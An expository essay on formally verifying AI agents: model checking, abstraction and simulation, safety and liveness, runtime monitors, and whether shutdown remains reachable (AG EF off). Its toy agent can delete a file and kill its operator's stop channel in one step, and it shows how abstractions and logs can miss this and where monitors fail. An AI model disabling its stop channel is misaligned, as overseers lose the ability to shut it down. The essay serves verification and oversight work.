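# The logical form of safety requirements on AI agents, and which of them abstraction can certify

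## Models of an agent, requirements on it, and abstraction

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. One branch of it, model checking, takes a finite graph of the situations a system can be in and a requirement written in a logic of time, and searches the graph for a violation. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson, and independently Joseph Sifakis, proposed the method in the early 1980s, and engineers now use it on circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. When a requirement fails, most model checkers return a counterexample, which is an execution that violates the requirement. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) stress in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*, how much users value these counterexamples.

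An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in steps, such as calling tools, editing files and sending messages. Safety requirements on agents come in several logical forms. "Never delete the backup" concerns every execution. "It is still possible to switch the agent off" concerns what remains possible at each moment. Other requirements concern what an operator can bring about whatever the agent does, whether two executions look alike to an observer, what somebody knows, or what the agent ought to do once it has broken a rule. Real agents are far too large to check directly, so engineers check a simplified model instead. For some of these forms, a proof that the model meets the requirement also applies to the agent, but for others it does not.

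### Transition systems, runs and trees

A transition system consists of a set of states, some of them initial, a set of allowed steps between states, and a label on each state that lists the basic facts true there. In *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, Grumberg writes it as M = (S, S₀, R, L) and requires every state to have at least one outgoing step. This makes every execution infinite, so definitions need no separate clause for executions that stop. A model of a system that stops has a loop at its final state, as in *Model Checking and Abstraction* (Clarke, Grumberg and Long, 1994).

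A run is an infinite sequence of states in which each step from one state to the next is allowed. Its trace is the sequence of the states' labels. A transition system does not specify the probability of a step or the reason for it. When a state has several outgoing steps, the choice between them may represent a decision by the agent, a command from the user, a tool failure, or the modeller's ignorance.

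Take an agent with three files to delete. Let k be the number of files left (3, 2, 1 or 0). The operator has a stop channel, which is live or dead. The rules are these:

- Each step deletes one file; at k = 0 the agent idles.
- While the channel is live, a step to "off" is also available, and off is permanent.
- At k = 2 with a live channel, the agent may also delete a file and kill the channel in one step (perhaps the file holds the channel's configuration).
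- No step deletes the backup.

The label 3L means three files left and a live channel, 1D means one file left and a dead channel, and so on. The agent starts in 3L. No run reaches 3D or 2D, so seven states remain.

| State | Facts in its label | Steps to |
|---|---|---|
| 3L | work, live, backup | 2L, off |
| 2L | work, live, backup | 1L, 1D, off |
| 1L | work, live, backup | 0L, off |
| 0L | done, live, backup | 0L, off |
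| 1D | work, backup | 0D |
| 0D | done, backup | 0D |
| off | off, backup | off |

"Work" means that the agent is on and files remain, and "done" means that the agent is on and no files remain. The state "off" does not include k or the channel, and "live" is false there by convention.

Only two runs avoid off. One is 3L, 2L, 1L, then 0L forever; the other is 3L, 2L, 1D, then 0D forever. All other runs enter off, either after zero, one or two deletions or after the agent has finished and idled for a while.

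Now suppose an observer sees everything except the channel. The two runs that avoid off then have the same trace: work, work, work, done, done, and so on. But from the third state onwards, a step to off is always available in one run and never available in the other. A single run does not record the steps that the agent could take but doesn't, whereas the tree of possible futures includes them. The root of this tree is the initial state, and each node branches into all the states one step away, so each node corresponds to a finite history and each infinite branch to a run. Grumberg, Kupferman and Sheinvald call this construction unwinding in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Simulation of Data-Parameterized Systems*. From 3L the tree branches into 2L and off, and 2L then branches three ways.

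### A short notation for requirements

Temporal logic adds a few operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Three of them describe a single run from a given point. G p means p holds at that point and always afterwards. F p means p holds at that point or at some later one. X p means p holds at the next state. Two quantifiers turn a condition on runs into a statement about a state: A means "on every run from here" and E means "on at least one run from here". A system satisfies a formula when all its initial states do.

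| Formula | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| AG backup | On every run, at every moment, the backup exists. |
| AF done | On every run, the agent sooner or later finishes. |
| EF off | On some run, the agent is off at some moment. |
| EG work | On some run, the agent works for ever. |
| EX off | Some next step leads to off. |
| AG EF off | From every reachable state, some run still leads to off. |

These readings give only the meanings of the formulas, some of which are false of the file-deleting agent. AF means that a condition will inevitably hold at some point, while EF means only that it could.

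A universal requirement contains only the quantifier A, and an existential one contains only E. These definitions apply only after negations have moved inwards until they stand directly in front of basic facts, because "not on every run" means "on some run not". For instance, the negation of AF done is the existential formula EG ¬done. AG EF off contains both quantifiers, so it is neither universal nor existential. LTL (linear temporal logic), a popular logic, has no quantifiers. Its users write a condition on runs and take it to apply to every run, so every LTL requirement is universal. The division into safety properties ("nothing bad happens") and liveness properties ("something good happens") is independent of this one.

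An algorithm can check such formulas on any finite graph. For EF p, it starts with the states whose label contains p, adds every state that has a step into the set, and repeats until the set stops growing. Clarke and colleagues report that for CTL, the logic in which every temporal operator has its own A or E directly in front, the running time is proportional to the size of the graph times the length of the formula. Formulas tend to be short, so the main difficulty is the size of the graph.

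### Why the checked model is smaller

The number of states in a system grows exponentially with the number of parts. Clarke and colleagues calculate that n processes with m states each can have mⁿ joint states, and that an n-bit counter has 2ⁿ. An agent responsible for a thousand named files, each present or gone, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) configurations, not counting the states of its channel or its instructions. This is called the state explosion problem, and complexity theory suggests that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case.

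Better data structures let checkers handle much larger systems. Listing states one by one is adequate for systems of about a million states. Binary decision diagrams, which store sets of states compactly, let checkers handle 10²⁰ states and later more than 10¹⁰⁰. In 1994 Clarke, Grumberg and Long combined these diagrams with abstraction and verified an arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each, which has more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

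Some systems have infinite state graphs. Grumberg and colleagues name message contents and process identifiers as typical causes, and an agent that reads and writes text of unlimited length also has an infinite graph. A checker cannot search all the states of such a system, but it can search those of a smaller, finite model.

### Building the abstract model

An abstraction starts with a function h that maps every concrete state to an abstract one, usually many to one. The abstract model has a step from a to b whenever some concrete state mapped to a has a step to some concrete state mapped to b. Similarly, an abstract state is initial whenever some initial concrete state is mapped to it. This is called existential abstraction because one such concrete step or state is enough.

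For the file-deleting agent, let h drop the channel and the exact value of k. Then h maps 3L, 2L, 1L and 1D to "work", 0L and 0D to "done", and off to "off". The initial abstract state is "work". The twelve concrete steps map to six abstract ones.

| Abstract step | Concrete steps behind it |
|---|---|
| work → work | 3L→2L, 2L→1L, 2L→1D |
| work → done | 1L→0L, 1D→0D |
| work → off | 3L→off, 2L→off, 1L→off |
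| done → done | 0L→0L, 0D→0D |
| done → off | 0L→off |
| off → off | off→off |

The three-state model has behaviour that the agent lacks. It can loop at work forever, whereas the agent runs out of files after three states at work. The model can also always step from done to off, but done stands for both 0L and 0D, and only 0L has that step.

In exchange, the abstract model is very small. It has the same three states and six steps whether the agent starts with thirty files or thirty million, and even when the original model leaves the starting number open and therefore has infinitely many states.

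Clarke, Grumberg and Long derive the abstract steps from the program text, without first building the huge concrete graph. They replace each operation with its effect on abstract values. Subtracting one from a positive number yields a positive number or zero, which gives both work → work and work → done. This method can add further steps because it treats the clauses of a rule separately. For example, the channel-killing rule has the clauses "k is 2" and "k goes down by one", which together leave k at 1. When the clauses are treated separately and applied to "positive", they also allow zero. Here the extra outcome, work → done, was already in the model. In general, a model derived this way has all the behaviour of the existential abstraction and may have more.

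### Labels when merged states disagree

The backup exists in every state merged into work, but the channel is live in 3L, 2L and 1L and dead in 1D. Whether or not work is labelled "live", a checker will therefore confirm something false about the agent. If work has the label, the checker will confirm AG (work → live), "whenever the agent is at work, its channel is live", although the channel is dead in 1D. If work lacks the label, "live" is false there under the usual convention, and the checker will confirm AG (work → ¬live), although the channel is live in 3L.

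One solution is to restrict the basic formulas that a requirement may use. In *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues say that a basic formula respects an abstraction when it has the same truth value in any two states that the abstraction merges. They prove their preservation theorem for requirements built only from such formulas. In the three-state model, these requirements can mention only work, done, off and backup. A requirement that mentions the channel needs a finer model.

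*Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems* (Dams, Gerth and Grumberg) keeps the full vocabulary and changes the labels. An abstract state gets the label p only if p holds in every state merged into it, and ¬p only if ¬p holds in every one. The state "work" then has neither "live" nor "¬live", and the checker confirms neither of the two false formulas. The drawback is that failing to confirm p no longer confirms ¬p, so some questions about the abstract model have no answer.

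The requirement determines which facts an abstraction should keep, and one abstraction is often not enough. Clarke, Grumberg and Long checked a 16-bit multiplier by keeping only remainders modulo 5, 7, 9, 11 and 32, one modulus at a time. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the five remainders determine the product exactly, since 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 32 = 110,880 is more than 2¹⁶. The checks took under half an hour, whereas checking the multiplier without abstraction was impractical. But the requirement allowed for overflow, so a multiplier that always reported overflow would have passed. To rule that out, they used another abstraction that kept each number's order of magnitude instead of its remainders.

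### Simulation, and why universal requirements carry over

What makes the three-state model a legitimate stand-in is a relation that Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, introduced for comparing programs. In its modern form, a simulation from a concrete model M to an abstract model M′ is a relation H between their states such that:

1. every initial state of M has an H-partner among the initial states of M′;
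2. partners have the same labels, over the facts that the requirement may use;
3. if s and a are partners and M has a step s → t, then M′ has a step a → b such that t and b are partners.

Simulation can equivalently be described as a game. A refuter moves along M, and a prover answers each move with a step in M′ to a state with the same label. M′ simulates M exactly when the prover can keep answering forever. For an existential abstraction, the prover simply answers each concrete step s → t with h(s) → h(t), which is an abstract step by construction.

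The theorem is that every universal requirement true of M′ is true of M. The proof is short for a requirement of the form A φ, where φ depends only on the trace. Assume that every run of M′ from an initial state satisfies φ. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be any run of M from an initial state, and let a₀ be an initial partner of s₀. Since s₀ → s₁, condition 3 gives a step a₀ → a₁ where a₁ is a partner of s₁. Repeating this for each later step gives a run of M′ with the same trace as the original. That run satisfies φ, so the original does too.

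For requirements with one A inside another, such as AG (p → AF q), the proof is by induction on the formula. It shows that if s and a are partners and a satisfies a universal formula, then s satisfies it too. For basic facts and their negations, this is condition 2. The cases for "and" and "or" follow directly from the claim for their parts. For A φ, any run from s can be copied to a run from a, as before. The copy satisfies φ, and applying the claim to the smaller formulas inside φ at each position shows that the original run does too. With the labels of Dams and colleagues, condition 2 weakens to "every label of a holds in s", and the proof still works.

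This proof maps each concrete run to an abstract one. Proving a requirement that contains the path quantifier E would need the reverse mapping, but an abstract run may have no corresponding concrete run. Clarke, Grumberg and Long state that abstraction may not preserve claims that a path exists.

Bisimulation requires steps to match in both directions. It preserves every formula in the notation above, but the 1994 paper reports that exact abstractions generally allow very little simplification. They allow none for the file-deleting agent, because an observer can tell all seven states apart by their possible futures, even without seeing the channel label.

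### Over-approximation, under-approximation and refinement

Existential abstraction always produces an over-approximation, which is a model that allows every behaviour of the concrete model and possibly more. If a universal requirement holds on the over-approximation, it also holds on the concrete model. If it fails, the concrete model may still satisfy it, so someone has to check the counterexample. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. If green and yellow are merged into "go", the abstract light can turn from red to go and stay there for ever, which the real light never does. A counterexample that the concrete model cannot produce is called spurious.

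Applied to the abstract run that stays at work, their remedy tracks which concrete states each position could represent. The first position can only be 3L, the second 2L, and the third 1L or 1D. No concrete state fits the fourth, so the run is spurious. It arises because the abstraction merges 1L and 1D, which have no step to another work state, with 3L and 2L, which do. The method splits work into these two pairs and checks again. A loop remains because 3L → 2L now starts and ends in the same abstract state, and another split removes it. The resulting model has five states and no run that stays at work forever. In a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, too large for the checkers the team had tried before, an automatic version of this procedure found a subtle error after three refinements.

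An under-approximation allows only behaviours the system really has, and perhaps not all of them. Removing the step 2L → 1D from the file-deleting agent leaves a model with five states, 3L, 2L, 1L, 0L and off. Every run of this model is also a run of the agent, so if the model has a run of some kind, the agent has one too, and existential requirements carry over. Universal requirements do not, because a run missing from the model may violate them. This matters for AI agents because people often write the model by hand from a description of the tools. A modeller who does not know that deleting a certain file disables the stop channel will draw this five-state model, and the theorem for universal requirements will not apply to it. A model may also add some behaviours and omit others, and then neither kind of requirement is guaranteed to carry over.

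Simulation can also be used to define refinement. The larger, vaguer system serves as the specification, and a more detailed system refines it if the specification simulates that system. Refinements chain together, so a universal requirement proved of the specification holds of every design below it, down to the code. A weaker condition is that every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification. This condition ignores when choices are made, so it does not preserve every universal requirement. Suppose agent X deletes a file and then either finishes or switches off. Agent Y deletes the file and, in the same step, enters one of two hidden modes, one leading only to "done" and the other only to "off". X and Y have the same traces, but Y does not simulate X, because neither of Y's modes has both continuations. The universal formula AX (AX done ∨ AX off), "after the next step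 it is already settled which of the two follows", is true of Y and false of X.

More generally, Grumberg and colleagues recall that whenever one finite system fails to simulate another, some universal formula is true of the first and false of the second. All universal requirements, including nested ones, therefore carry over from one system to another exactly when the first simulates the second. Testing for simulation takes time polynomial in the size of the two systems, whereas comparing sets of traces is PSPACE-complete, and no polynomial algorithm is known for such problems. Even engineers who care only about traces often look for a simulation first, since finding one is enough to show that every trace of the simulated system is also a trace of the other.

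## Requirements on every run: safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport, Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider developed the view that a requirement is a set of acceptable runs. A system meets the requirement when all its runs are in the set. Lamport's *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) describes such a requirement as a predicate that is true or false of an individual run.

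The distinction between safety and liveness grew out of older work on programs that compute an answer and stop. Robert Floyd showed in 1967 how to prove that such a program gives the right answer if it stops, and that it does stop. Few concurrent programs are meant to stop, so in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) Lamport generalised the first property to safety, which concerns what a program may do, and the second to liveness, which concerns what it must eventually do.

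The case for this position is strong. A single bad run is enough to show that a system violates a requirement of this kind, and an engineer can examine that run to debug the system. Removing runs never makes a compliant system violate the requirement, because the remaining runs were already acceptable. By the simulation theorem, a proof on an over-approximating model also holds for the agent. Safety and liveness also each have their own proof method. However, Lamport (2024) acknowledges in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that people want programs to satisfy many conditions that are not predicates on single executions.

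### The two definitions

Let σ be an infinite sequence of states and σ[i] its first i states. Write αβ for the finite sequence α followed by the infinite sequence β. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, define the two classes as follows:

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σ[i]β is outside P for every β.
- P is a liveness property if, for every finite α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

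"Never delete the backup" is a safety property. A run violates it at the first state without a backup, and nothing later can undo the violation. "Eventually done or off" is a liveness property, because any finite log could still continue to a state where the agent is done or off. To refute a liveness property on a finite model, a checker therefore has to show an infinite run, which it usually gives as a path into a loop.

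Both definitions consider all sequences of states, including those the system cannot produce. "Eventually off" is therefore a liveness property, even though the file-deleting agent can never reach off after 3L, 2L, 1D. Somebody who knows the agent's rules can tell at 1D that the requirement will fail, but nobody can tell this from the log alone.

A bad event happens at an identifiable point, but a good one may be spread over the whole run. Alpern and Schneider's example is starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often. They argue that no definition of liveness could be more permissive than theirs, because if some finite beginning of a run had no acceptable continuation, that beginning would be a bad event and the requirement would be partly about safety.

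Stricter definitions of liveness exclude requirements that most people would count as liveness. Under Sistla's "absolute liveness", for example, an acceptable run must stay acceptable when any finite sequence is added before it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" does not qualify, because a run with no requests and no answers is acceptable, but adding an unanswered request at the start makes it unacceptable.

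### Every condition on runs combines the two

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. One example is "the agent keeps the backup intact until the task is done, and it finishes the task". In temporal logic this is backup U done, where p U q means that q holds at some point and p holds at every earlier point. It is not a safety property, because a run that keeps the backup intact but never finishes the task violates it, even though every finite prefix of that run could be continued in a way that satisfies it. It is not a liveness property, because no continuation can satisfy it once the agent has deleted the backup too early.

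Alpern and Schneider prove that every set of runs P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, in which safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, but the same argument works with finite beginnings alone. The safety property is C(P), the set of all sequences each of whose finite beginnings also begins some run in P. The liveness property is L, which contains all of P and every sequence outside C(P).

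- C(P) is a safety property. If σ is outside C(P), some σ[i] begins no member of P. Every continuation of σ[i] has the same beginning, so it is outside C(P) too.
- L is a liveness property. Take any finite α. If α begins a member of P, that member is a continuation in L. If not, every continuation of α is outside C(P) and therefore in L.
- Their intersection is P. Every member of P is in both sets. Conversely, a sequence in L is either in P or outside C(P), so a sequence in both L and C(P) must be in P.

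For backup U done, C(P) is the requirement that the backup exists at every state until the agent is first done. A run in which the agent works forever and keeps the backup satisfies C(P). L is the requirement that the agent finishes or loses the backup before finishing. Alpern and Schneider pair C(P) with the simpler liveness property "the agent finishes", which gives the same intersection. Lamport shows that C(P) is the strongest safety property that P implies, so any finite log that shows a violation of P also shows a violation of C(P).

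Requiring several safety properties together always gives another safety property, but requiring several liveness properties together may not give a liveness property. "Eventually the channel is live forever" and "eventually the channel is dead forever" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. Alpern and Schneider prove that, if there are at least two states, every set of runs is the intersection of two liveness properties. Gordon Plotkin, who had suggested the topological view to them, disliked their definition of liveness because the class is not closed under intersection. Someone writing requirements therefore needs to check a list of "eventually" clauses together as well as one by one.

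### Invariants and variant functions

To prove a safety property, an engineer looks for an invariant, a condition true in every reachable state. The usual proof shows that the condition holds initially and that every step preserves it. "The backup exists" can be proved directly this way, because it holds in 3L and no step deletes the backup.

When a safety property depends on the past, the engineer adds a variable that records the relevant history. Lamport points out that this turns any safety property into an invariant. The safety half of backup U done needs only one flag, which becomes true when the agent is first done and stays true afterwards. The invariant is then "the flag is true or the backup exists".

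Liveness needs a further argument, because an invariant does not rule out repeating the same states forever. The engineer finds a variant function, a non-negative whole number that every step lowers until the good event happens. For "eventually done or off", the engineer can use k, the number of remaining files. Every step from a work state either lowers k or switches the agent off, and at k = 0 the agent is done.

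Alpern and Schneider (1986), in *Recognizing Safety and Liveness*, explain why knowing whether a requirement is a safety or a liveness property tells an engineer what kind of proof to look for. They express a requirement as a deterministic Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads a run and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states infinitely often. If the requirement is a safety property, the machine can reject a run only by reaching an input for which it has no transition, and an invariance argument can show that this never happens. If it is a liveness property, the machine always has a transition but may circle forever among unmarked states. Ruling this out takes a variant function, together with invariants that relate the machine's states to the program's.

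### What the three-state model certifies

Checking five requirements on the three-state model of the file-deleting agent gives these results:

| Requirement | Class | True of the agent? | True of the abstract model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes the backup | safety | yes | yes | certified |
| The backup exists until the agent is done, if it ever is | safety | yes | yes | certified |
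| Eventually done | liveness | no | no | real violation |
| Eventually done or off | liveness | yes | no | false alarm |
| Done or off within three steps | safety | yes | no | false alarm |

All three abstract states carry the label "backup", so the checker certifies AG backup.

"Eventually done" fails because the operator can switch the agent off first. The abstract counterexample, work followed by off forever, matches a real run of the agent, 3L followed by off forever. The combined requirement backup U done therefore also fails, although its safety half holds. An operator who wants a working stop channel has to accept a weaker requirement, such as AF (done ∨ off).

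The agent satisfies this weaker requirement within three steps, but the abstract model violates it because of the spurious loop at work. This false alarm does not make the method unsound. The simulation theorem covers liveness as well as safety, so if the abstract model had satisfied AF (done ∨ off), the agent would satisfy it too. The false alarm takes some of the engineer's time and leaves a true requirement uncertified, but it does not lead anyone to rely on a false one.

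Splitting abstract states, as in the refinement procedure of Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, removes this alarm for three files but becomes impractical for larger tasks. If the agent can pass through more work states in a row than the model has abstract work states, some abstract state must occur twice, and the abstract model can then repeat the part in between forever. Thirty million files therefore require thirty million abstract work states, and no finite number is enough if the starting number of files is unspecified.

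A variant function avoids the splitting. Every concrete step that the abstraction maps to work → work lowers k, and no step raises it, so no run of the agent can take such steps infinitely often. The checker can therefore ignore abstract runs that repeat work → work infinitely often. Every remaining run reaches done or off, so the three-state model certifies the requirement. The engineer has to prove only this one fact about k, either on the concrete system or directly from the program text.

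### Deadlines

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A run violates "done or off within three steps" exactly when its first four states are all work states, so a finite log is enough to show a violation. The abstract model still gives a false alarm, but the counterexample is now finite instead of an infinite loop. The abstraction dropped k, which the deadline depends on, so the model allows four work states in a row even though the agent cannot produce them.

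Setting a deadline also means working out a number of steps. For an agent with n files the right bound is n steps, and if each deletion takes several tool calls, the engineer has to count those too. Lamport concedes that "eventually" is useless in theory, because a program that terminates may take a billion years to do so. He defends it on practical grounds, because proving that a program terminates is easier than proving a time limit, and a program that never terminates misses every limit. Working out why a program terminates also helps an engineer judge how long it will take.

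### Agents that stop midway

If a modeller drops the rule that every state has an outgoing step and represents a crash as a state without one, simulation can certify a false liveness property.

Suppose an agent has three files, deletes one and crashes. The agent's model has two states, 3 and 2, both labelled "work", and a single step 3 → 2. In the abstract model, the agent deletes all the files: 3 → 2 → 1 → 0, where state 0 is labelled "done" and loops to itself. The abstract model simulates the agent's model if we pair states that have the same number. The initial states are paired, paired states have the same labels, and the step 3 → 2 has a match. The crashed state has no steps, so there is nothing more to match. AF done is true of the abstract model but false of the agent, which stops with two files left.

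Lecture slides from RWTH Aachen's *Advanced model checking* show that, under simulation, every finite trace of the concrete system is always a trace of the abstract one. This covers safety, because a finite trace is enough to violate a safety property. Liveness needs the same guarantee for complete traces, which requires a further condition. A later lecture in the course applies this condition only to the concrete system, which must have no terminal states.

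If we add the usual loop at the final state, as Alpern and Schneider do, the crashed agent has a step 2 → 2 and a run that stays at work forever. The abstract model has no such run, so it no longer simulates the agent, and the false certificate no longer follows.

Lamport's temporal logic of actions has the opposite default, since the formula that describes the allowed steps also permits the system to stop at any point. A modeller who wants progress has to add a separate condition, such as that whenever some step is possible, a step eventually happens. The file-deleting agent's rules build this condition in, because no work state has a loop. If the agent could hang at 3L while waiting for a tool that never replies, 3L would need a loop. "Eventually done or off" would then be false, and the abstract loop at work would be a correct warning.

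### Enforcing a requirement while the agent runs

A developer can put a monitor between the agent and its tools instead of proving a requirement in advance. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that observe each step of a program and stop the program before it breaks a policy. Firewalls and operating-system kernels work this way. Schneider shows that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

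His argument starts from the fact that a monitor can observe only the run so far. The monitor has no information about other possible runs, so the policy must be a condition on single runs. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to reject it even when some continuation would otherwise repair it, because the program might stop right there. Any rejection comes after finitely many steps. A policy with these features is a safety property, since every violation has a finite beginning that no continuation repairs.

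One of Schneider's examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second it allows every action except sending. A similar monitor could enforce the safety half of backup U done by stopping the file-deleting agent before it deletes the backup while work remains, but it could not make the agent finish. Schneider gives an example of the same limit in commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has received payment from doing anything except deliver, but the seller may still do nothing.

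A monitor that works by stopping the program also cannot enforce some safety properties. For example, it cannot enforce "No user waits more than a given number of seconds for a resource", because time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is a number of execution steps, a monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps. Developers can combine any of these monitors, and together they enforce all their policies. A monitor can also enforce a stricter policy than the one intended, but this can block harmless runs, and the strictest policy blocks every run.

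These limits apply to halting monitors, not to verification. A theorem prover can examine all possible runs before the program starts. It may prove that an agent eventually finishes, even though no halting monitor could force it to.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study a stronger kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. They require that the monitor's output always obey the policy and that runs that already obey it pass through unchanged. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had taken effect, then release them once the whole series is acceptable.

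This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, where an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. These include every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a policy that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds every action until the program performs the audit. The policy has to accept the empty run, because that is all the monitor lets through if the program never performs the audit.

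With the same allowance for the empty run, backup U done is a renewal property. A monitor can hold the deletions in a staging area and carry them out only when the last one arrives. If the agent stalls halfway, the disk stays as it was. The monitor therefore enforces "all or nothing", which is useful for a file-deleting agent but weaker than making the agent finish.

Edit automata cannot enforce termination. Every finite beginning of an endless run is acceptable under that policy, so the monitor has no basis for withholding any of the run. Edit automata can enforce the rule that a program eventually closes every resource it opens if there is only one resource, but not if there are two or more. If the program always opens one resource before it closes another, a monitor that waits until all are closed would withhold an acceptable run forever.

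The technique also assumes that the monitor can hide an action from the outside world until later. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this fails for email, because a monitor cannot hold back a message and still get the recipient's reply. An agent's file deletions can wait in a staging area, but a message that needs a reply has to go out before the monitor knows how the run will end. The monitor may also be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key it does not have.

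## Requirements that something remains possible: shutdown, undo and recovery

An operator who installs a stop channel needs shutdown to remain available at every moment, even if nobody ever orders it. Requirements on runs fit this need badly, because "eventually off" requires a shutdown even if nobody wants one, and "never off" forbids shutdown altogether. On one view, therefore, some requirements concern the options open at a state rather than the events on a run. For shutdown, the formula is AG EF off, which means that from every reachable state, some run still leads to off. Lamport has objected to requirements of this kind.

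Possibility requirements need fewer assumptions about the agent's surroundings. A tool that never replies can make "eventually done or off" false, as in the previous section, but AG EF (done ∨ off) stays true because a waiting agent can still step to 2L or off. *Stop It, and Be Stubborn!* (Valmari, 2015) distinguishes "must progress", where every path leads to the desired state, from "may progress", where at least one path does. May progress does not require fairness, the assumption that the system eventually takes a step that stays available. Valmari admits that may progress might be too weak in practice, but considers it much better than nothing.

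### Four requirements about options

EF off concerns only the initial state. The file-deleting agent satisfies it, because a step to off is available at 3L. An agent that offered one chance of shutdown and then destroyed its stop channel would satisfy it too.

AG EF off requires that off be reachable from every reachable state. The algorithm from the first section checks this by searching backwards from off. The first round adds 3L, 2L, 1L and 0L, and the second adds nothing. The agent can reach 1D and 0D, which the search did not add, so AG EF off is false. The counterexample consists of the path 3L, 2L, 1D and the set {1D, 0D}, which no step leaves. The path alone would not prove the violation, since an agent with a live channel could also finish its work without being switched off.

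AG EF off allows long delays. If an agent reads its stop channel only after the last deletion, off is reachable from every reachable state, but an operator may have to wait for thirty million deletions. AG EF≤m off limits the delay by requiring a path to off of at most m steps from every reachable state. For m = 1, this is equivalent to AG EX off, because off has a transition to itself. Larger limits can be written by nesting EX, so EF≤2 off is short for off ∨ EX (off ∨ EX off).

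Undo requires that after any step, some run restores the earlier condition. For a single condition p, this is AG (p → AX EF p). Under this formula, p can still become unrecoverable after later steps. For example, an agent might move a file to a recycle bin, from which it can either restore the file or purge it. With p as "the file is in its folder", the formula is true because the agent can restore the file right after the move. But the agent can also purge the file, which makes p unrecoverable. The formula AG (p → AG EF p) excludes this by requiring p to stay recoverable from then on.

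If undo must restore the whole state, every step from s to t needs a path back from t to s. For a system with one initial state, this is equivalent to requiring that the initial state always remains reachable. If every step can be undone, the system can return from any reachable state to the initial one by undoing its steps in reverse order. Conversely, if the initial state can be reached from every reachable state, the system can return to it from t and then follow the original path to s.

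The file-deleting agent has no undo, since no step raises k. Its designer could add steps that restore files from the backup, but the agent could then delete and restore the same file forever, which would make "eventually done or off" false. Full undo also conflicts with permanent shutdown, because no step leaves the off state, so an undo requirement for such an agent has to exempt shutdown.

### Why no condition on traces expresses AG EF off

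Consider two agents, S and T, that wait for work. T has a trap state with the same label as its ordinary waiting state.

| State | Label | Steps in S | Steps in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | on | wait, off | wait, off, trap |
| trap | on | (no such state) | trap |
| off | off | off | off |

The two agents have the same traces: "on" forever, or "on" one or more times followed by "off" forever. When T enters the trap, its trace is "on" forever, which S also produces by looping at its waiting state. But AG EF off is true of S and false of T, because T cannot reach off from the trap.

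A system satisfies a condition P on traces when all its traces do. S and T have the same traces, so either both satisfy P or neither does. Therefore no such condition, including any LTL formula, agrees with AG EF off on both systems. The same is true of requirements that compare several traces with each other, because they also depend only on a system's set of traces.

The file-deleting agent gives a second example. Suppose its labels omit the channel. Deleting the step 2L → 1D then removes only one run, which has the same trace as the run through 1L. The set of traces therefore stays the same, but AG EF off changes from false to true.

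An auditor therefore cannot determine from logs of behaviour whether an agent satisfies AG EF off, however many logs they collect. Even a complete list of the possible behaviours of S and T would not distinguish them. A successful shutdown drill shows that off was reachable when the drill began, but T can pass such a drill too. Logging the channel's status would make the trap visible, but the auditor would still have to establish that an agent whose status reads "live" can be switched off. To do so, they would need the agent's code or an accurate model, because the claim is about which steps are available.

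### How both kinds of model certify a false requirement

The next table compares the agent with the three-state over-approximation from the first section and with the five-state under-approximation that lacks the step 2L → 1D.

| Requirement | Agent | Over-approximation | Under-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF off | true | true | true |
| AG EF off | false | true | true |
| AG EX off | false | true | true |

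Every state of the three-state model has a step to off, so a checker confirms AG EF off and even AG EX off. An operator who relied on this result would find at 1D that the stop channel no longer works. Unlike the false alarms in the previous section, this error leads somebody to trust a requirement that the system does not meet.

The simulation theorem does not apply, because AG EF off is not a universal requirement. The abstract state work has a step to off because 3L, 2L and 1L do, but it also represents 1D, which does not. Existential abstraction can therefore add a path to the model that makes an EF requirement true even though the agent lacks that path. It cannot reliably certify even the simple requirement EF off, which would also wrongly hold in the model for an agent that started in 1D.

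Two remedies from the first section do not help here. Restricting the basic facts in a requirement changes nothing, because AG EF off contains only "off", and merged states already agree on it. Refinement starts from a spurious counterexample, but the checker reports success, so it produces none.

A negative answer can be more reliable. Suppose that every abstract state represents at least one reachable state of the agent, and that some reachable abstract state a has no path to off. Then a represents some reachable concrete state s. Any path from s to off would map to an abstract path from a to off, so s has no path to off either and the violation is real. Such a model can therefore reliably refute AG EF off but not confirm it, whereas it can reliably confirm universal requirements but not refute them.

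The under-approximation fails for AG EF off because AG concerns every reachable state, and this model omits 1D and 0D. It fails even though it has the same traces as the agent when the channel is hidden. It does correctly certify EF off, since all its paths exist in the agent. Certifying AG EF off requires a model that covers every reachable state and whose paths to off all exist in the agent.

If a model is bisimilar to the agent and satisfies AG EF off, meaning that a state labelled "off" can be reached from every reachable state, then the agent satisfies it too. Let s be any reachable state of the agent. Bisimulation matches the path to s with a path in the model, which ends at a partner a of s. Since the model satisfies AG EF off, some path leads from a to a state labelled "off". Bisimulation also matches the model's steps with steps of the agent, so the agent has a matching path from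 s that ends in a state labelled "off".

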